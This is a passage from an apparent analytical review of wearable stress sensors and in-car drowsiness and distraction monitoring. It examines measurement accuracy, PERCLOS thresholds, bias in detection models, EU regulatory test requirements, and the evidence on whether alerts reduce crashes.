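The models did far better on known people than on new ones, but the temperature row gives reason to doubt the scores in the right-hand column. The temperature model detected an average of 34% of the cases of each state in new people, about what guessing among three states would achieve, yet it was almost perfect on known people. Each participant had only one session, and slices from neighbouring moments could fall on either side of the split between training and test data. Temperature changes slowly, so the model may have matched a test slice to a nearly identical training slice from seconds earlier.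 Oliver and Dakshit warn that the scores on known people don't show the model would work on the same person in a later session.

The movement row is also odd, because an accelerometer measures only motion, yet it beat skin conductance on new people. Presumably the participants moved differently in the three conditions, and a model can use those differences to score well without detecting stress.

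*Volatile Organic Compounds for Stress Detection* (2025) found a similar drop. In its test of 24 people, which combined heart, skin and gas sensors, accuracy fell from 77% to 65% on people left out of the training data. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 39% to 94%, and an employer could not know beforehand which workers the system would be least accurate for. In *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025), accuracy on people left out of training averaged 71% in a dataset covering stress and exercise, 63% in one covering exams, and 50% in one covering mental load.

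People differ in resting heart rate, breathing and how much they sweat, and a ring or strap fits each of them differently. Calibrating the system to each worker probably helps, but it requires examples of that worker under stress, and somebody has to label them, usually by asking the worker.

### From the laboratory to the working day

Laboratory stress is strong and starts on cue, while the person sits or stands where the researcher wants them. Everyday stress is often milder and mixed with the effects of climbing stairs, eating and talking, and equipment fails more often outside the laboratory. *A six-week longitudinal dataset of wearable and self-reported stress measurements* (Halmich, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports on working adults who wore a sensor on the upper arm. Of the 46 who finished, 15 had incomplete or unusable recordings because of connection problems, phone updates or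 not wearing the device, even though participants needed a signal for only 10% of the time to stay in the study.

*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually large comparison of a watch's stress scores with self-reported stress. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin watch for about three months, and four times a day their phones asked them to rate "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The watch uses heart rate, heart-rate variability and movement to calculate a stress score from 0 to 100. For 730 students, the researchers compared each answer with the average watch score in the surrounding half hour.

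A one-point rise in reported stress went with a rise of 0.49 in the watch's score, so going from "not at all" stressed to "very much" would add about three points out of 100. On a standardised scale, where 1 would be a perfect match, the link was 0.026. A substantial number of students had lower scores when they felt more stressed. Scores varied far more with time of day, and were about 19 to 23 points higher later in the day than in the morning. The researchers tried 15 ways of lining up reported stress with the watch's scores, and none changed the overall result.

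Garmin's stress score may partly track excitement. In *Are you stressed or just excited*, 95 students reported their emotions five times a day for 28 days. The score rose with moderate and strong positive emotions and showed no association with negative ones. The paper calls the name "Stress Score" misleading. Laboratory results are slightly better. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), the score followed heart rate and heart rate variability but was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people felt. Heart rate alone was a better predictor.

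Findings from students may not apply to lorry drivers or nurses, and the studies of people at work are smaller. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*, had 52 nurses in Taiwan wear the same Garmin model for 90 days. Night-shift nurses had stress scores 12 points lower than day-shift nurses, and those who changed shift at least twice a month scored 15 points lower than those on a fixed schedule. A likelier explanation than lower stress is that the score partly reflects the body clock and daily activity. Only seven of the nurses worked nights. The researchers did not compare the scores with how stressed the nurses felt, and they want that done before anyone uses the results in occupational health.

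Time of day also complicates a study of 30 men who run a road-tunnel control room. In *Perceived stress, coping strategies, HRV-based stress index, and attentional performance*, Šimůnková, Kozáková and Hon (2026) measured a stress index based on heart-rate variability in two rounds during a 12-hour shift, starting at about 11:00 and 16:00. The average rose from 45.5 to 54.9 out of 100. The rise may reflect accumulating strain, but the researchers did not record meals or caffeine or take a reading at the start of the shift. The men shared one device, so each round took about two and a half hours and the first ran across lunchtime. Their scores on a concentration test did not change significantly over the shift.

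### Is self-report the wrong yardstick?

Defenders of wearables can argue that the questionnaires are at fault. *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom* (Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2023) lists the common complaints that people answer carelessly, interpret questions differently and misremember. Phone prompts reduce the memory problem but interrupt people. Siepe and colleagues used a single question, and many of their students reported little stress, which makes any link harder to find.

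Random error does weaken a correlation, and there is a formula for how much. If $r$ is the true correlation, and $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the shares of variation in each measure that aren't noise, a study will observe on average

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

If half the variation in both the students' answers and the watch's scores was noise, the observed correlation of 0.026 would imply a true one of about 0.05, which is still almost nothing. For noise to hide a true correlation of 0.30, the strength of the link between feelings and faces, it would have to make up more than 90% of the variation in both measures. That is hard to believe of these students, because their ratings of how well they had slept had a correlation of 0.26 with the watch's record of sleep duration, ten times as high. The formula doesn't cover systematic error, such as a student always understating stress. But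 the researchers compared each student with the same student at other times, so a constant habit like that wouldn't matter much.

A stronger argument is that strain on the body can matter even when the person doesn't feel it. Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which the same Garmin model recorded higher heart rates and stress scores after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. The watch had detected a real physical change that these people hadn't noticed. A worker's heart might likewise be under strain for months before she complained.

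This is a fair case for measuring the body, but if the score is meant to measure bodily strain, researchers should test it against later illness, sick leave or errors, which none of these field studies did. An employer would also need to know that the strain came from the job, which was not true of the vaccinated people. *Wearable devices and ecological momentary assessment EMA in the workplace* (2026), a plan for a study of work stress, recommends combining body measures with self-report because a single biological marker can hardly isolate the effect of work.

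### Uses that survive

Following one person over time is the most defensible use, because it removes the differences between people. A driver who compares her readings at the same hour each week, and allows for things like coffee or a cold, may learn something from an unusual rise. *Digital phenotyping for assessment and prediction of interoception, chronic stress, and self-regulation* (2026), a review, describes a study of 168 office workers in which a wristband estimated whether their questionnaire stress scores had risen or fallen. It was right 69.1% of the time. That is a real signal, but the errors, and the students whose scores moved in the wrong direction, show that even a trend needs checking with the person concerned.

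Group studies of workload can also work. A carmaker comparing two dashboard designs can test the same drivers on the same road at the same hour, and average out the effects of coffee and good news. In the student data, individual readings typically differed from the statistical model's prediction by about 22 points. The average of 400 independent readings with that much scatter would be uncertain by only about one point. Healey and Picard suggested pooling commuters' records in this way to show city planners which stretches of road were hardest on drivers. But averaging won't remove anything that differs systematically between the groups, such as heat if one design is tested in July and the other in March.

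Body readings are not a sound basis for judging an individual worker. *Evaluating Wearable Electrodermal Activity as a Candidate Digital Biomarker of Occupational Well-Being* (Salonius, Kytölä and colleagues, 2026) analysed 75 of the knowledge workers given skin conductance rings at three Finnish companies. Among people who reported unpleasant feelings, higher average arousal went with lower burnout and higher engagement, but by the model's figures the link almost disappears for people whose typical mood was 5 on a seven-point scale. Employees at risk of burnout had higher readings than healthy colleagues from midday to midnight. Those who probably had burnout, a group with only seven sets of readings, did not differ significantly from the healthy ones. A manager looking for the highest readings could therefore have missed the people in the worst state.

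## Detecting drowsiness and distraction

A driver monitoring system has less to infer than a stress monitor or an emotion classifier, because a camera can record whether the driver's eyes are open and where they point. The hard part is deciding how much eyelid closure amounts to drowsiness and how long a glance at the dashboard is too long.

### From eyelids to an alarm

In each video frame, software marks points, called landmarks, on the lids and corners of the driver's eyes. It divides the height of each eye's opening by its width and averages the two results. *Real-Time Eye Blink Detection using Facial Landmarks* (Soukupová and Čech, 2016) proposed this eye aspect ratio to detect blinks. Because it is a ratio, it stays the same when the driver leans towards the camera or tilts her head sideways.

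PERCLOS is the share of frames in which the ratio is below a threshold. At 30 frames a second, a PERCLOS of 15% over one minute means the eyes were closed in 270 of 1,800 frames, or for nine seconds in total. A system set to warn at 12% would sound its alarm.

Some of those nine seconds may be ordinary blinking. If the driver blinked 15 times for a fifth of a second each, blinks account for 90 of the closed frames. Excluding them lowers PERCLOS to 10%, and the same system gives no warning. In a review, *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, Abe (2023) found that some studies leave out closures shorter than 250, 400 or 500 milliseconds, while others count every blink.

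PERCLOS also depends on the ratio below which software counts an eye as closed. Soukupová and Čech used 0.2 as a simple cut-off for detecting blinks, and *Eye aspect ratio for real-time drowsiness detection to improve driver safety* (2022) got its best results at 0.18. But sleep researchers usually count an eye as closed only when it is at least 70% or 80% closed. If an eye is 30 pixels wide and normally open 10 pixels, the lids are still 6 pixels apart at a ratio of 0.2, so the eye is only 40% closed. Software that uses 0.2 will therefore report a higher PERCLOS than a sleep laboratory would for the same driver, and an alarm set to a level from laboratory research would go off too often.

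Turning the head causes the opposite error. A turned eye looks narrower in the image but just as tall, so its ratio rises. At 45 degrees the width shrinks by about 30%, and a drooping eye with a true ratio of 0.15 measures 0.21, which counts as open. Soukupová and Čech found that a fixed threshold also failed when people smiled, because smiling narrows the eyes. When the landmark software made a mistake, it seemed more likely to place the points as if the eye were open, which is the worse error for a drowsiness alarm.

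PERCLOS owes its reputation largely to a 1990s experiment funded by the US Department of Transportation and summarised in the Federal Highway Administration's *PERCLOS* (1998). Fourteen men stayed awake in a laboratory for 42 hours. Every two hours they spent 20 minutes pressing a button whenever a light appeared, and a response that took longer than half a second counted as a lapse. Trained scorers used video of the men's faces to rate how far their eyes had closed. Glare spoiled the video of four men. For the other ten, the correlation between PERCLOS and lapses ranged from 0.67 to 0.97 across the sessions. The other techniques and the men's own ratings of their sleepiness did less well.

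Those correlations compare whole 20-minute sessions. Every technique did worse in minute-by-minute comparisons, but an alarm has to work on a scale of minutes or less. The researchers also relied on human scorers. Carmakers have since automated the measurement, but Abe notes that instruments measuring the same person at the same time can give different PERCLOS values.

### Steering, lane position and gaze

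The older method needs no camera on the driver. It records the steering angle or the car's distance from the lane markings, and checks whether small corrections are being replaced by larger, later ones. One common measure is the standard deviation of lane position, which describes how much the car wanders around its average position. A car that is alternately 10 cm left and 10 cm right of that average has a deviation of 10 cm. If the swings grow to 35 cm over an hour on the same straight motorway, the driver may be getting sleepy. But a crosswind or texting can produce the same figures, and constant turning in town hides the pattern. The method also detects sleepiness only after the driving has got worse.

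To detect distraction, a camera system estimates which way the driver's head and pupils point, then extends a line from the eyes until it meets something, such as the windscreen, a mirror, the central screen or the driver's lap. Engineers divide the cabin into zones, and the system times how long the gaze stays in a zone that has nothing to do with driving. The car warns the driver when this "dwell time" passes a limit. A glance is easy to detect when the whole head turns. The industry calls this an "owl" movement, a term also used in a draft test protocol from Euro NCAP (2024), the body that awards cars their safety stars. A glance is harder to detect when a driver lowers only her eyes to a phone, because only her pupils and lids move, and sunglasses can hide both.

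A timer for single glances misses the way people usually text at the wheel, which is in repeated short glances. A driver who repeatedly looks down for 1.5 seconds and up for half a second has her eyes off the road for 4.5 of every six seconds. A preparatory study for the European Commission's distraction rule noted that drivers commonly switch back and forth in this way. It identified one published danger threshold for this pattern, more than two seconds with eyes off the road within any six.

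### Yardsticks that disagree

Developers usually check a drowsiness detector against the driver's own rating on the Karolinska scale, an observer's rating, brain activity, reaction times or lane-keeping. *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* (2026) compared several of these measures using data from 61 people driving an instrumented vehicle on real roads. The researchers relied on undemanding driving to make normally rested drivers sleepy, which is closer to an ordinary long trip than keeping them awake all night would be.

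The drivers' ratings of their own drowsiness tended to be higher than those given by the researcher riding with them and by observers who scored them afterwards. Measured against combined indices of drowsiness, the drivers' ratings detected 64% to 74% of the drowsy periods, with false-alarm rates of 22% to 32%. Observers' ratings and eye closure did better. Lane position reliably separated alert, moderately drowsy and drowsy driving, and combining measures worked better than using any one alone.

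Some of the disagreement is noise, but the measures also record different things. A man fighting sleep on an empty motorway can truthfully rate his sleepiness at 8 out of 9 while his eyes are open and his car is in the middle of the lane. Being asked for a rating may wake him up a little. Ten minutes later he may feel no worse but drift over the line. Electroencephalography doesn't resolve the disagreement, because someone has to choose which brain-wave pattern counts as drowsy. In the 42-hour experiment, the correlations of two brain-wave algorithms with the men's lapses ranged from 0.31 in one man to 0.95 in another.

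Two devices that measure eyelid closure can give different results. Abe's review includes a study of 22 young adults who drove a simulator after a night without sleep. One commercial device recorded their eyes as closed for more of the time than after a normal night, while another recorded no change. A carmaker could reach different conclusions about the same drivers depending on which device it used as the reference.

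### Whose eyes the software knows

A fixed eye-ratio threshold can misclassify drivers whose eyes are naturally narrow. If a driver's eyes are 30 pixels wide and normally open 5.5 pixels, the ratio is 0.18. Software with a threshold of 0.2 would count every frame as closed and put her PERCLOS at 100% while she was wide awake. *Adjusting eye aspect ratio for strong eye blink detection* proposes a modified ratio because eye size varies between people. Measuring closure against each driver's own open eyes would remove most of this error, provided she is alert during calibration.

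Modern detectors often use a neural network trained on labelled faces instead of the ratio, which can introduce a different bias. *Who does drowsiness detection protect?* (2026), from ALFIE, an EU-funded project on ethical AI, reports an audit of six such models, five publicly available and one the auditors' own. The auditors tested each model on both the full camera image and the cropped face, giving 12 configurations. They used about 2,000 images from three public driving datasets, half of them showing drowsy drivers. Five annotators labelled each driver's apparent ethnicity and gender, as well as glasses and facial hair.

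The auditors scored performance with F1, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 100. Every configuration had a gap of 27 to 42 points between the ethnic groups it served best and worst. African and Middle Eastern drivers were most often among the worst served. The other gaps were smaller:

| Comparison | Configurations with a significant gap in this direction |
|---|---|
| Men detected better than women | 7 of 12 |
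| Glasses wearers detected worse than others | 9 of 12 |
| Bearded drivers detected better than others | 9 of 12 |

The result for glasses is unsurprising because they cover the eyes. A beard shouldn't make sleepiness easier to see, and the auditors suspect that the models had learned accidental patterns in their training images. One model missed 31% of drowsy women and 15% of drowsy men, a difference that its overall accuracy did not show. The two models that looked fairest on an averaged score were close to guessing at random, so they were about equally inaccurate for everyone.

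Most of these models are free to download, and they classified single images. A production system that watches a driver for a minute may well do better. Part of the ethnic gap could also come from differences in camera and lighting, if most of the drivers in one group came from one dataset. But ALFIE found that researchers in this field often acknowledge bias and rarely measure it, so carmakers have little published evidence that their own systems are free of it.

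### What European law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new cars, vans, lorries and buses to have separate drowsiness and distraction warning systems, and limits the data these systems may keep. The Commission set the technical requirements in two later regulations. Drowsiness warnings became compulsory in all new vehicles in July 2024, according to ALFIE. Distraction warnings became compulsory in new vehicle types the same month, according to a UK government summary of the rule, and in all new cars and vans on 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

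The European Commission sets out the drowsiness requirements in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) and the distraction requirements in the *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023).

| | Drowsiness | Distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | Steering or lane position; a camera is optional | Direction of gaze |
| Switches on above | 70 km/h | 20 km/h |
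| Must warn | When the driver reaches 8 on the Karolinska scale (7 is allowed) | After 6 seconds of looking down, or 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more |
| Minimum number of test drivers | 10 | 1 |
| Pass mark | Average sensitivity above 40%, or 35% on an open road | No test point missed three times running |
| Numerical limit on false alarms | None | None |

Level 8 on the Karolinska scale means "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". In the drowsiness test, drivers rate themselves about every five minutes once they report some signs of sleepiness, and each rating covers the previous five minutes. Carmakers may use another measure, such as electroencephalography or PERCLOS, if they can show that it matches the scale. They may also pass by meeting a statistical criterion, the option the Commission prefers, which is meant to ensure that the system has at least 20% sensitivity for nearly all drivers.

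The distraction rule divides the driver's view into three areas, and only looking at the lowest one counts as distraction. That area is roughly everything more than 30 degrees below eye level, except the windscreen and windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side. It includes the lap, the gear lever and most central screens. The warning must be visual, with a sound or a vibration as well. Drivers may turn off the distraction system or its warnings, and may silence the drowsiness warnings, but everything comes back on at the next start.

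These requirements may soon spread beyond Europe. In March 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on the EU's distraction rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

### What a car can miss and still pass

If ten people each become drowsy once during testing, the system needs to warn at least five of them to pass in a simulator, or four on an open road. A car can therefore go on sale even if its system failed to warn six of the ten drowsy drivers in a road test.

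The scoring is generous. A warning counts as correct if the driver's drowsiness rating just before or after it is 7 or higher, but a miss counts only if the driver reaches 8 without a warning. The calculation excludes drivers who never become drowsy, along with their false alarms. A device that beeped every five minutes whatever the driver did would score 100%. An approval authority would presumably reject it, since the rule also requires manufacturers to minimise errors, but the rule sets no numerical limit on false alarms.

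The Commission said it set the pass mark low because the systems measure drowsiness indirectly, people differ in how it affects them, and the technology was still immature in 2021. Drivers may also overrate their own sleepiness, as the 61 in the road study did, which is a reason the Commission did not give. If so, some of the "missed" drivers were never as drowsy as they said, and the system performs better than its score suggests. Optalert's *How to Validate a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* argues that testing against the Karolinska scale measures the wrong thing. Optalert sells a rival measure, but the road study supports at least part of its complaint.

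The distraction test is stricter in one respect. A test driver looks in turn at every listed place the car has, such as each knee, the glove box, the air vents and the central screen, at two speeds, and the car fails if it misses any one of them three times in a row. But a driver can still hold a phone near the bottom of the windscreen, turn round to talk to a child in the back, or text in short glances without triggering a required warning. At 100 km/h, a car covers 97 metres in the 3.5 seconds before a warning is required. Because the time limit drops at 50 km/h, a driver doing 49 km/h can travel 82 metres looking at her lap before the car has to warn her, while one doing 50 km/h can travel only 49 metres.

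The test requires only one driver, who must have no glasses, hat, mask or facial hair unless the manufacturer chooses to allow them. A car can therefore pass this test without a driver in glasses, although most configurations in the ALFIE audit were worse at detecting drowsiness in people who wore them. Manufacturers must also give the authority results from repeated tests with a representative group of drivers and a list of the system's known limitations, but the rule doesn't require them to publish these documents.

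### False alarms in cars on sale

Neither regulation requires carmakers to publish a false-alarm rate, so the public learns about the systems on sale mostly from people who find them annoying. In Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* (2026), reviewers complain that cars often mistake normal blinking and head movements for drowsiness and tell them to take a break. These complaints show that false alarms happen but not how often, because reviewers don't usually mention the times when a system correctly stayed silent.

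Some complaints are about the time limit for looking away rather than the accuracy of the measurement. Reason, a US magazine, reports a worry that cars will warn drivers every time they change the radio station. The law requires a warning only after the driver has looked down for 3.5 seconds, which is a long time to spend changing a station, but carmakers may choose to warn sooner. An independent test could distinguish faulty measurement from overly strict settings by using several production cars on the same route, with a second camera recording where the driver really looked. It would also let buyers compare cars.

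False alarms could eventually have more serious consequences in the United States than in Europe, where a car that wrongly detects drowsiness sounds a warning. A 2021 US infrastructure law requires new cars to have technology that identifies a driver who is impaired or over the alcohol limit and can "prevent or limit" the operation of the car, so a false alarm might stop a sober driver from getting home. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, was supposed to write the detailed rules by 2024. According to Reason, it missed that date and now aims to finish by 2027, after which carmakers would have some time to comply. Carscoops's forecast of a compulsory US rollout by 2027 is therefore probably too early. In June 2026 the regulator was still asking for comments on a single experiment with a prototype that combines gaze, heart-rate variability,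 lane position and time to collision.

### Why eyelids are easier than feelings, and what they miss

Researchers can make almost anyone drowsy by keeping them awake, and can confirm it objectively from slow reactions or a wandering car. Distraction is even easier to test, because a tester can ask a driver to look at the glove box and know where her eyes should be. Researchers have no comparable way to induce and verify anger. The signal is also part of the hazard, since closed eyes are dangerous at speed whatever the cause, whereas a scowl does not affect steering. Acted data can still make results unreliable. Yang and colleagues provide 230 acted clips for fatigue detection, but the clips average seven seconds, which is too short to calculate PERCLOS over one minute.

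The main gap in PERCLOS is that it can miss sleepy drivers whose eyes stay open. Abe lists an experiment in which ten adults stayed awake for up to 28 hours and their PERCLOS did not change, even during a reaction test like the one used in the 1990s. The measure is also weak at detecting moderate drowsiness, when a warning would leave drivers the most time to find a lay-by. It may be less reliable for older drivers too. In one study, drivers in two age groups drove round a closed track for two hours after 29 hours awake while a commercial camera monitored them. PERCLOS rose in the 16 drivers aged 21 to 33 but did not change in the 17 aged 50 to 65. The eyelid data alone are not enough to determine whether the older drivers coped better with the lost night or the camera missed their sleepiness.

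The camera misses daydreaming for a similar reason. A driver rehearsing an argument in her head can still have her eyes on the road. The EU rule lets carmakers add warnings for this kind of distraction but doesn't require any.

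## Whether monitoring prevents accidents

A camera that detects a drowsy driver prevents a crash only if she was heading for one and the warning changes what she does. Evidence that drowsy or angry drivers crash more, or that software can detect them, doesn't show that monitoring saves lives, though people often cite it as if it did. Some of these drivers go undetected, and some ignore the warning. Suppose drowsy drivers have 10% of a fleet's crashes, an alarm detects 40% of those drivers (about what EU law requires), and half of the drivers it warns pull over and sleep. The alarm can then prevent at most 10% × 40% × 50%, or 2%, of the fleet's crashes.

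### How much riskier drowsy driving is

Police reports are a poor source on drowsiness because officers have no breath test for it and a crash tends to wake the driver. Police recorded drowsiness in only 1.5% of US fatal crashes in 2023. In *Wake Up Call 2026 Update*, a General Motors-supported report for state highway safety officials, Macek (2026) prefers an estimate of 17.6%. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety got this figure by applying a model built on detailed crash investigations to fatal crashes from 2017 to 2021. At that rate, about 6,300 people would have died in crashes involving a drowsy driver in 2023, ten times the official 633. Macek attributes these deaths to drowsy driving, but the model estimates only how often a driver was drowsy, and some of those drivers would have crashed anyway.

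Naturalistic driving studies use cameras and sensors to record volunteers driving their own cars as usual for a year or two, so they don't depend on police reports. More than 3,500 Americans took part in the largest such study between 2010 and 2013. For the AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes*, researchers measured eyelid closure in the last one to three minutes before 701 of that study's crashes, and judged the driver drowsy in about 9% of them. They left out another 204 crashes, including those in which glare, dark sunglasses or poor video hid the driver's eyes.

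Dingus, in *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results*, compared crashes from the same study with ordinary driving. He directs the institute at Virginia Tech that led the study. He counted a driver as drowsy if her PERCLOS was above 12%. That was true in about 10% of 905 crashes and about 6% of ordinary driving. An odds ratio compares the two. It is the odds of finding a drowsy driver before a crash, divided by the odds of finding one at other times:

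$$\frac{10/90}{6/94} \approx 1.7$$

Dingus reports an odds ratio of 2.8. This is higher than 1.7 probably because he compared drowsy driving with "model driving", in which the driver is alert, attentive and sober, and he notes that this comparison raises the odds ratios. The 1.7 is probably the better guide for judging an alarm, because a driver who wakes up properly goes back to her usual driving, and drivers in the study were doing something distracting more than half the time.

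Estimates of how often people drive drowsy depend heavily on the definition. Macek's estimate is 1.57% of driving, from the same recordings and research team as the 6% figure. It apparently counts only drivers who looked drowsy to the person coding the video, while the 6% figure comes from measuring drivers' eyelids.

### The tenfold risk for emotional drivers

In a 2016 analysis of the same 905 crashes, Dingus and his colleagues found that drivers who were observably angry, sad, crying or agitated had nearly ten times the crash risk of model drivers, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016). This is the figure that advocates of emotion recognition in cars would most like to use.

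Such episodes are rare. According to the summary in NEJM Journal Watch, drivers showed some impairment, meaning drowsiness, strong emotion, or apparent use of alcohol or drugs, during 1.92% of ordinary driving. Subtracting the 1.57% for drowsiness leaves 0.35% for emotion and intoxication together, assuming that few drivers were both drowsy and emotional. If all of the 0.35% was emotion and the risk really was ten times that of other driving, emotional drivers would account for about 3.4% of crashes. A system that detected every emotional driver and instantly returned them to normal would prevent about 3% of crashes, and a real system would prevent far fewer.

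The tenfold figure may not reflect any effect of emotion. In the same analysis, drivers who were interacting with a child in the back seat had a lower risk than model drivers, presumably because parents drive more carefully, or at safer times of day, with a child in the car. Anger could likewise look more dangerous than it is. A man who is late for work may be both angry and speeding, and travelling well above the limit carried about 13 times the risk. A system that calmed him would not make him any less late, so he might keep speeding.

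The order of events matters too. Dingus describes reviewing video from 20 seconds before the event that set off each crash until 10 seconds after it. If the coders used that window for emotion, they would have counted a driver as emotional even if she shouted only after another car cut in front of her. *From emotion to safety-critical events* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the sequence in 193 emotional episodes from 7.8 hours of naturalistic recordings. In 80% of the crashes and 67% of the near-crashes, the driver showed emotion, then made an error, and the safety-critical event followed. This gives some support to the idea that emotion comes first. But when something in the driving itself had provoked the anger, drivers were more likely to make the error before they showed any emotion. In those cases, a camera that detects angry faces would have responded too late to prevent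 the error.

Most other research on anger and crashes uses questionnaires, which measure how easily someone gets angry rather than whether they are angry now. *Driving Anger, Aberrant Driving Behaviors, and Road Crash Risk* summarises earlier studies that linked a tendency to anger with near misses and, in one case, with crashes in a simulator. Two earlier studies looked for a link with real crashes and found none. *Prevalence and factors associated with road traffic crashes among truck drivers*, a study from southeast Iran, found that when anger was considered alone, each extra point on an anger scale went with 4% higher odds of having crashed in the previous three years. In a model that combined several factors, careful driving was the driving style that mattered most.

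*Examining the Effect of Emotional Attributes on Self-Reported Driving Behaviors* (Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that bus drivers in Suzhou who reported crashes scored differently on depression, anxiety and anger from those who didn't, and concluded that companies need to monitor these states continuously. The finding doesn't justify that conclusion. Crashes can themselves make drivers anxious, and if a questionnaire can identify troubled drivers, companies can help them without using sensors.

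### What an alarm did in one lorry fleet

The evidence that warnings change behaviour is stronger for drowsiness than for any other state. The most informative case is an Australian freight company that fitted driver-facing cameras to its lorries between 2011 and 2015. At first the cameras recorded without warning anyone. Later, when a driver's eyes closed for too long, an alarm sounded and the seat vibrated. Finally, dispatchers also heard about each confirmed episode and could phone the driver, suggest a break or send a replacement. Staff at the camera maker's monitoring centre checked a three-second video of every episode, and counted it only if the driver's eyes were closed for at least 1.5 seconds.

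| What followed a detected episode | Trips with a confirmed episode | Change in hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.74% | |
| Alarm and seat vibration | 1.3% | down 66% |
| Alarm, vibration and notice to the company | 0.18% | down 94% |

The data cover 342 lorries and nearly 80 million kilometres, and the results held for the 16 lorries present throughout. Seeing Machines, which makes the camera, paid for the analysis and employed one of the researchers as its chief scientist for human factors. *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets* (Lenné and Fitzharris, 2016) reported a similar fall of 93% over five months with the same technology in 49 lorries at three South African companies.

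The alarm barely shortened the episodes that still happened, from an average of 2.5 seconds when the camera was silent to 2.3 seconds. Most of the improvement came from fewer episodes, which suggests that drivers changed something earlier, perhaps by resting more or stopping sooner. Drivers may also have found ways not to set off the camera. Some sunglasses block the infrared light it depends on, and the software discards video in which it can't track the eyelids. There is no evidence that drivers did this, but the same camera sounded the alarm and counted the episodes, so its data can't rule it out.

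There was no comparison fleet either, so the 94% includes the effect of anything else the company changed over those years. It already had a strong safety programme, and it introduced new material on fatigue and health in 2011. The study had no data on who was driving on any trip, what dispatchers did after a call, or crashes. Long eye closures are dangerous, and 94% fewer of them is very probably good, but that doesn't mean 94% fewer drowsy crashes, since sleepy people also crash with their eyes open.

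Private motorists have no dispatcher to alert, so ordinary cars can't get the extra gain from telling the company. EU law requires only a warning to the driver, which makes the 66% figure for driver warnings alone more relevant, though even that came from professional drivers who knew that their employer took fatigue seriously.

Reporting risky driving to the company doesn't prevent accidents if the company does nothing about it. Heavy Duty Trucking, a US trade magazine, describes a bus driver whose monitoring system had logged 71 risky events in the year before he crashed. He was on the company's list of its 20 worst drivers.

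### Studies that count crashes

Few independent evaluations use crashes as the outcome. One is *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), by the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses US insurance claims. It compared claims for Mazdas with different sets of safety features, over 11.3 million insured vehicle years (a vehicle year is one car insured for one year). Claims generally fell further as Mazda added features, but there was no further reduction when the only addition was Driver Attention Alert, which tells tired or inattentive drivers to take a rest.

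This is weak evidence against driver monitoring in general. Mazda's alert estimates fatigue from a forward-facing camera and other vehicle data, not from a camera on the driver. It works only at 41 to 86 mph and after about 20 minutes of driving, according to *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), from HLDI's sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Most insurance claims are for low-speed bumps in car parks, which no drowsiness alert would prevent. If drowsy crashes were 9% of the total and the alert had prevented a quarter of them, claims would have fallen by about 2%, which is easy to miss when comparing two groups of cars.

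Vendors claim much larger reductions. One seller of fleet cameras advertises a 73% fall in crashes over 30 months among larger customers that buy its full package of cameras, alerts and coaching. The figure compares customers with their own past records, so it may include improvements the package didn't cause. Companies often buy safety equipment after a bad year, and the next year is usually better anyway. Customers that buy the full package are also probably working on safety in other ways.

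Monash University's *Driver monitoring technology could prevent thousands of serious road injuries* starts its forecast from an Australian study of people hospitalised after crashes, which found that distraction and drowsiness contributed to around 40% of the crashes. Monitoring could prevent at most that share, and any estimate of how much it would prevent depends on assumptions about how drivers react.

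However, the system that Monash researchers had in mind does more than warn the driver. Under the safety protocol that Euro NCAP introduced in January 2026, a car that detects a drowsy or distracted driver also makes its collision-avoidance systems more sensitive, so it reacts sooner to hazards. This seems the most promising use of driver monitoring in private cars, because it works even if the driver ignores the warning. The evidence for automatic braking is also much stronger than the evidence for alerts. Mazdas with only the most basic version of automatic braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property.

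### When drivers ignore the alarm

Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 American owners of cars with a driver-facing camera that monitors drowsiness and distraction. The system has three levels of drowsiness warning: one beep and a message to take a break, then five beeps and "stay alert", then beeping that continues until the driver's eyes open. Of the 1,163 owners who had received any drowsiness warning in the past month, about 60% had received a second-level warning. About a fifth of that 60% had also heard the continuous beeping.

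Many drivers seem to have heard the advice to take a break and kept driving. That is probably part of the explanation, though the stronger warning could have come on a different day, and some warnings at every level were false. Among owners who had received a drowsiness alert, 81% said they had got one when they weren't drowsy, and 12% said they had got one when they were about to fall asleep. People who hear many false alarms tend to stop reacting to true ones, which is called alarm fatigue.

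Owners were nonetheless fairly happy. Seventy per cent wanted the system in their next car, and only 4% had turned it off in their personal settings, mostly because it gave too many alerts. Nineteen per cent believed that an alert had helped them avoid a crash. But only 1.7% of the people Subaru invited completed the survey, most respondents were men over 60, and nobody compared their crash records with those of similar drivers. Drivers also can't easily report missed alerts, because someone who nods off for two seconds may never know it.

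A driver who obeys the warning by taking a break may not stay safe for long. Macek cites a 2025 study in which breaks improved drowsy people's driving only for a limited time, though the benefit lasted longer with caffeine. She compares alarms to the rumble strips at the edge of a motorway, which wake drifting drivers but don't stop them from driving on.

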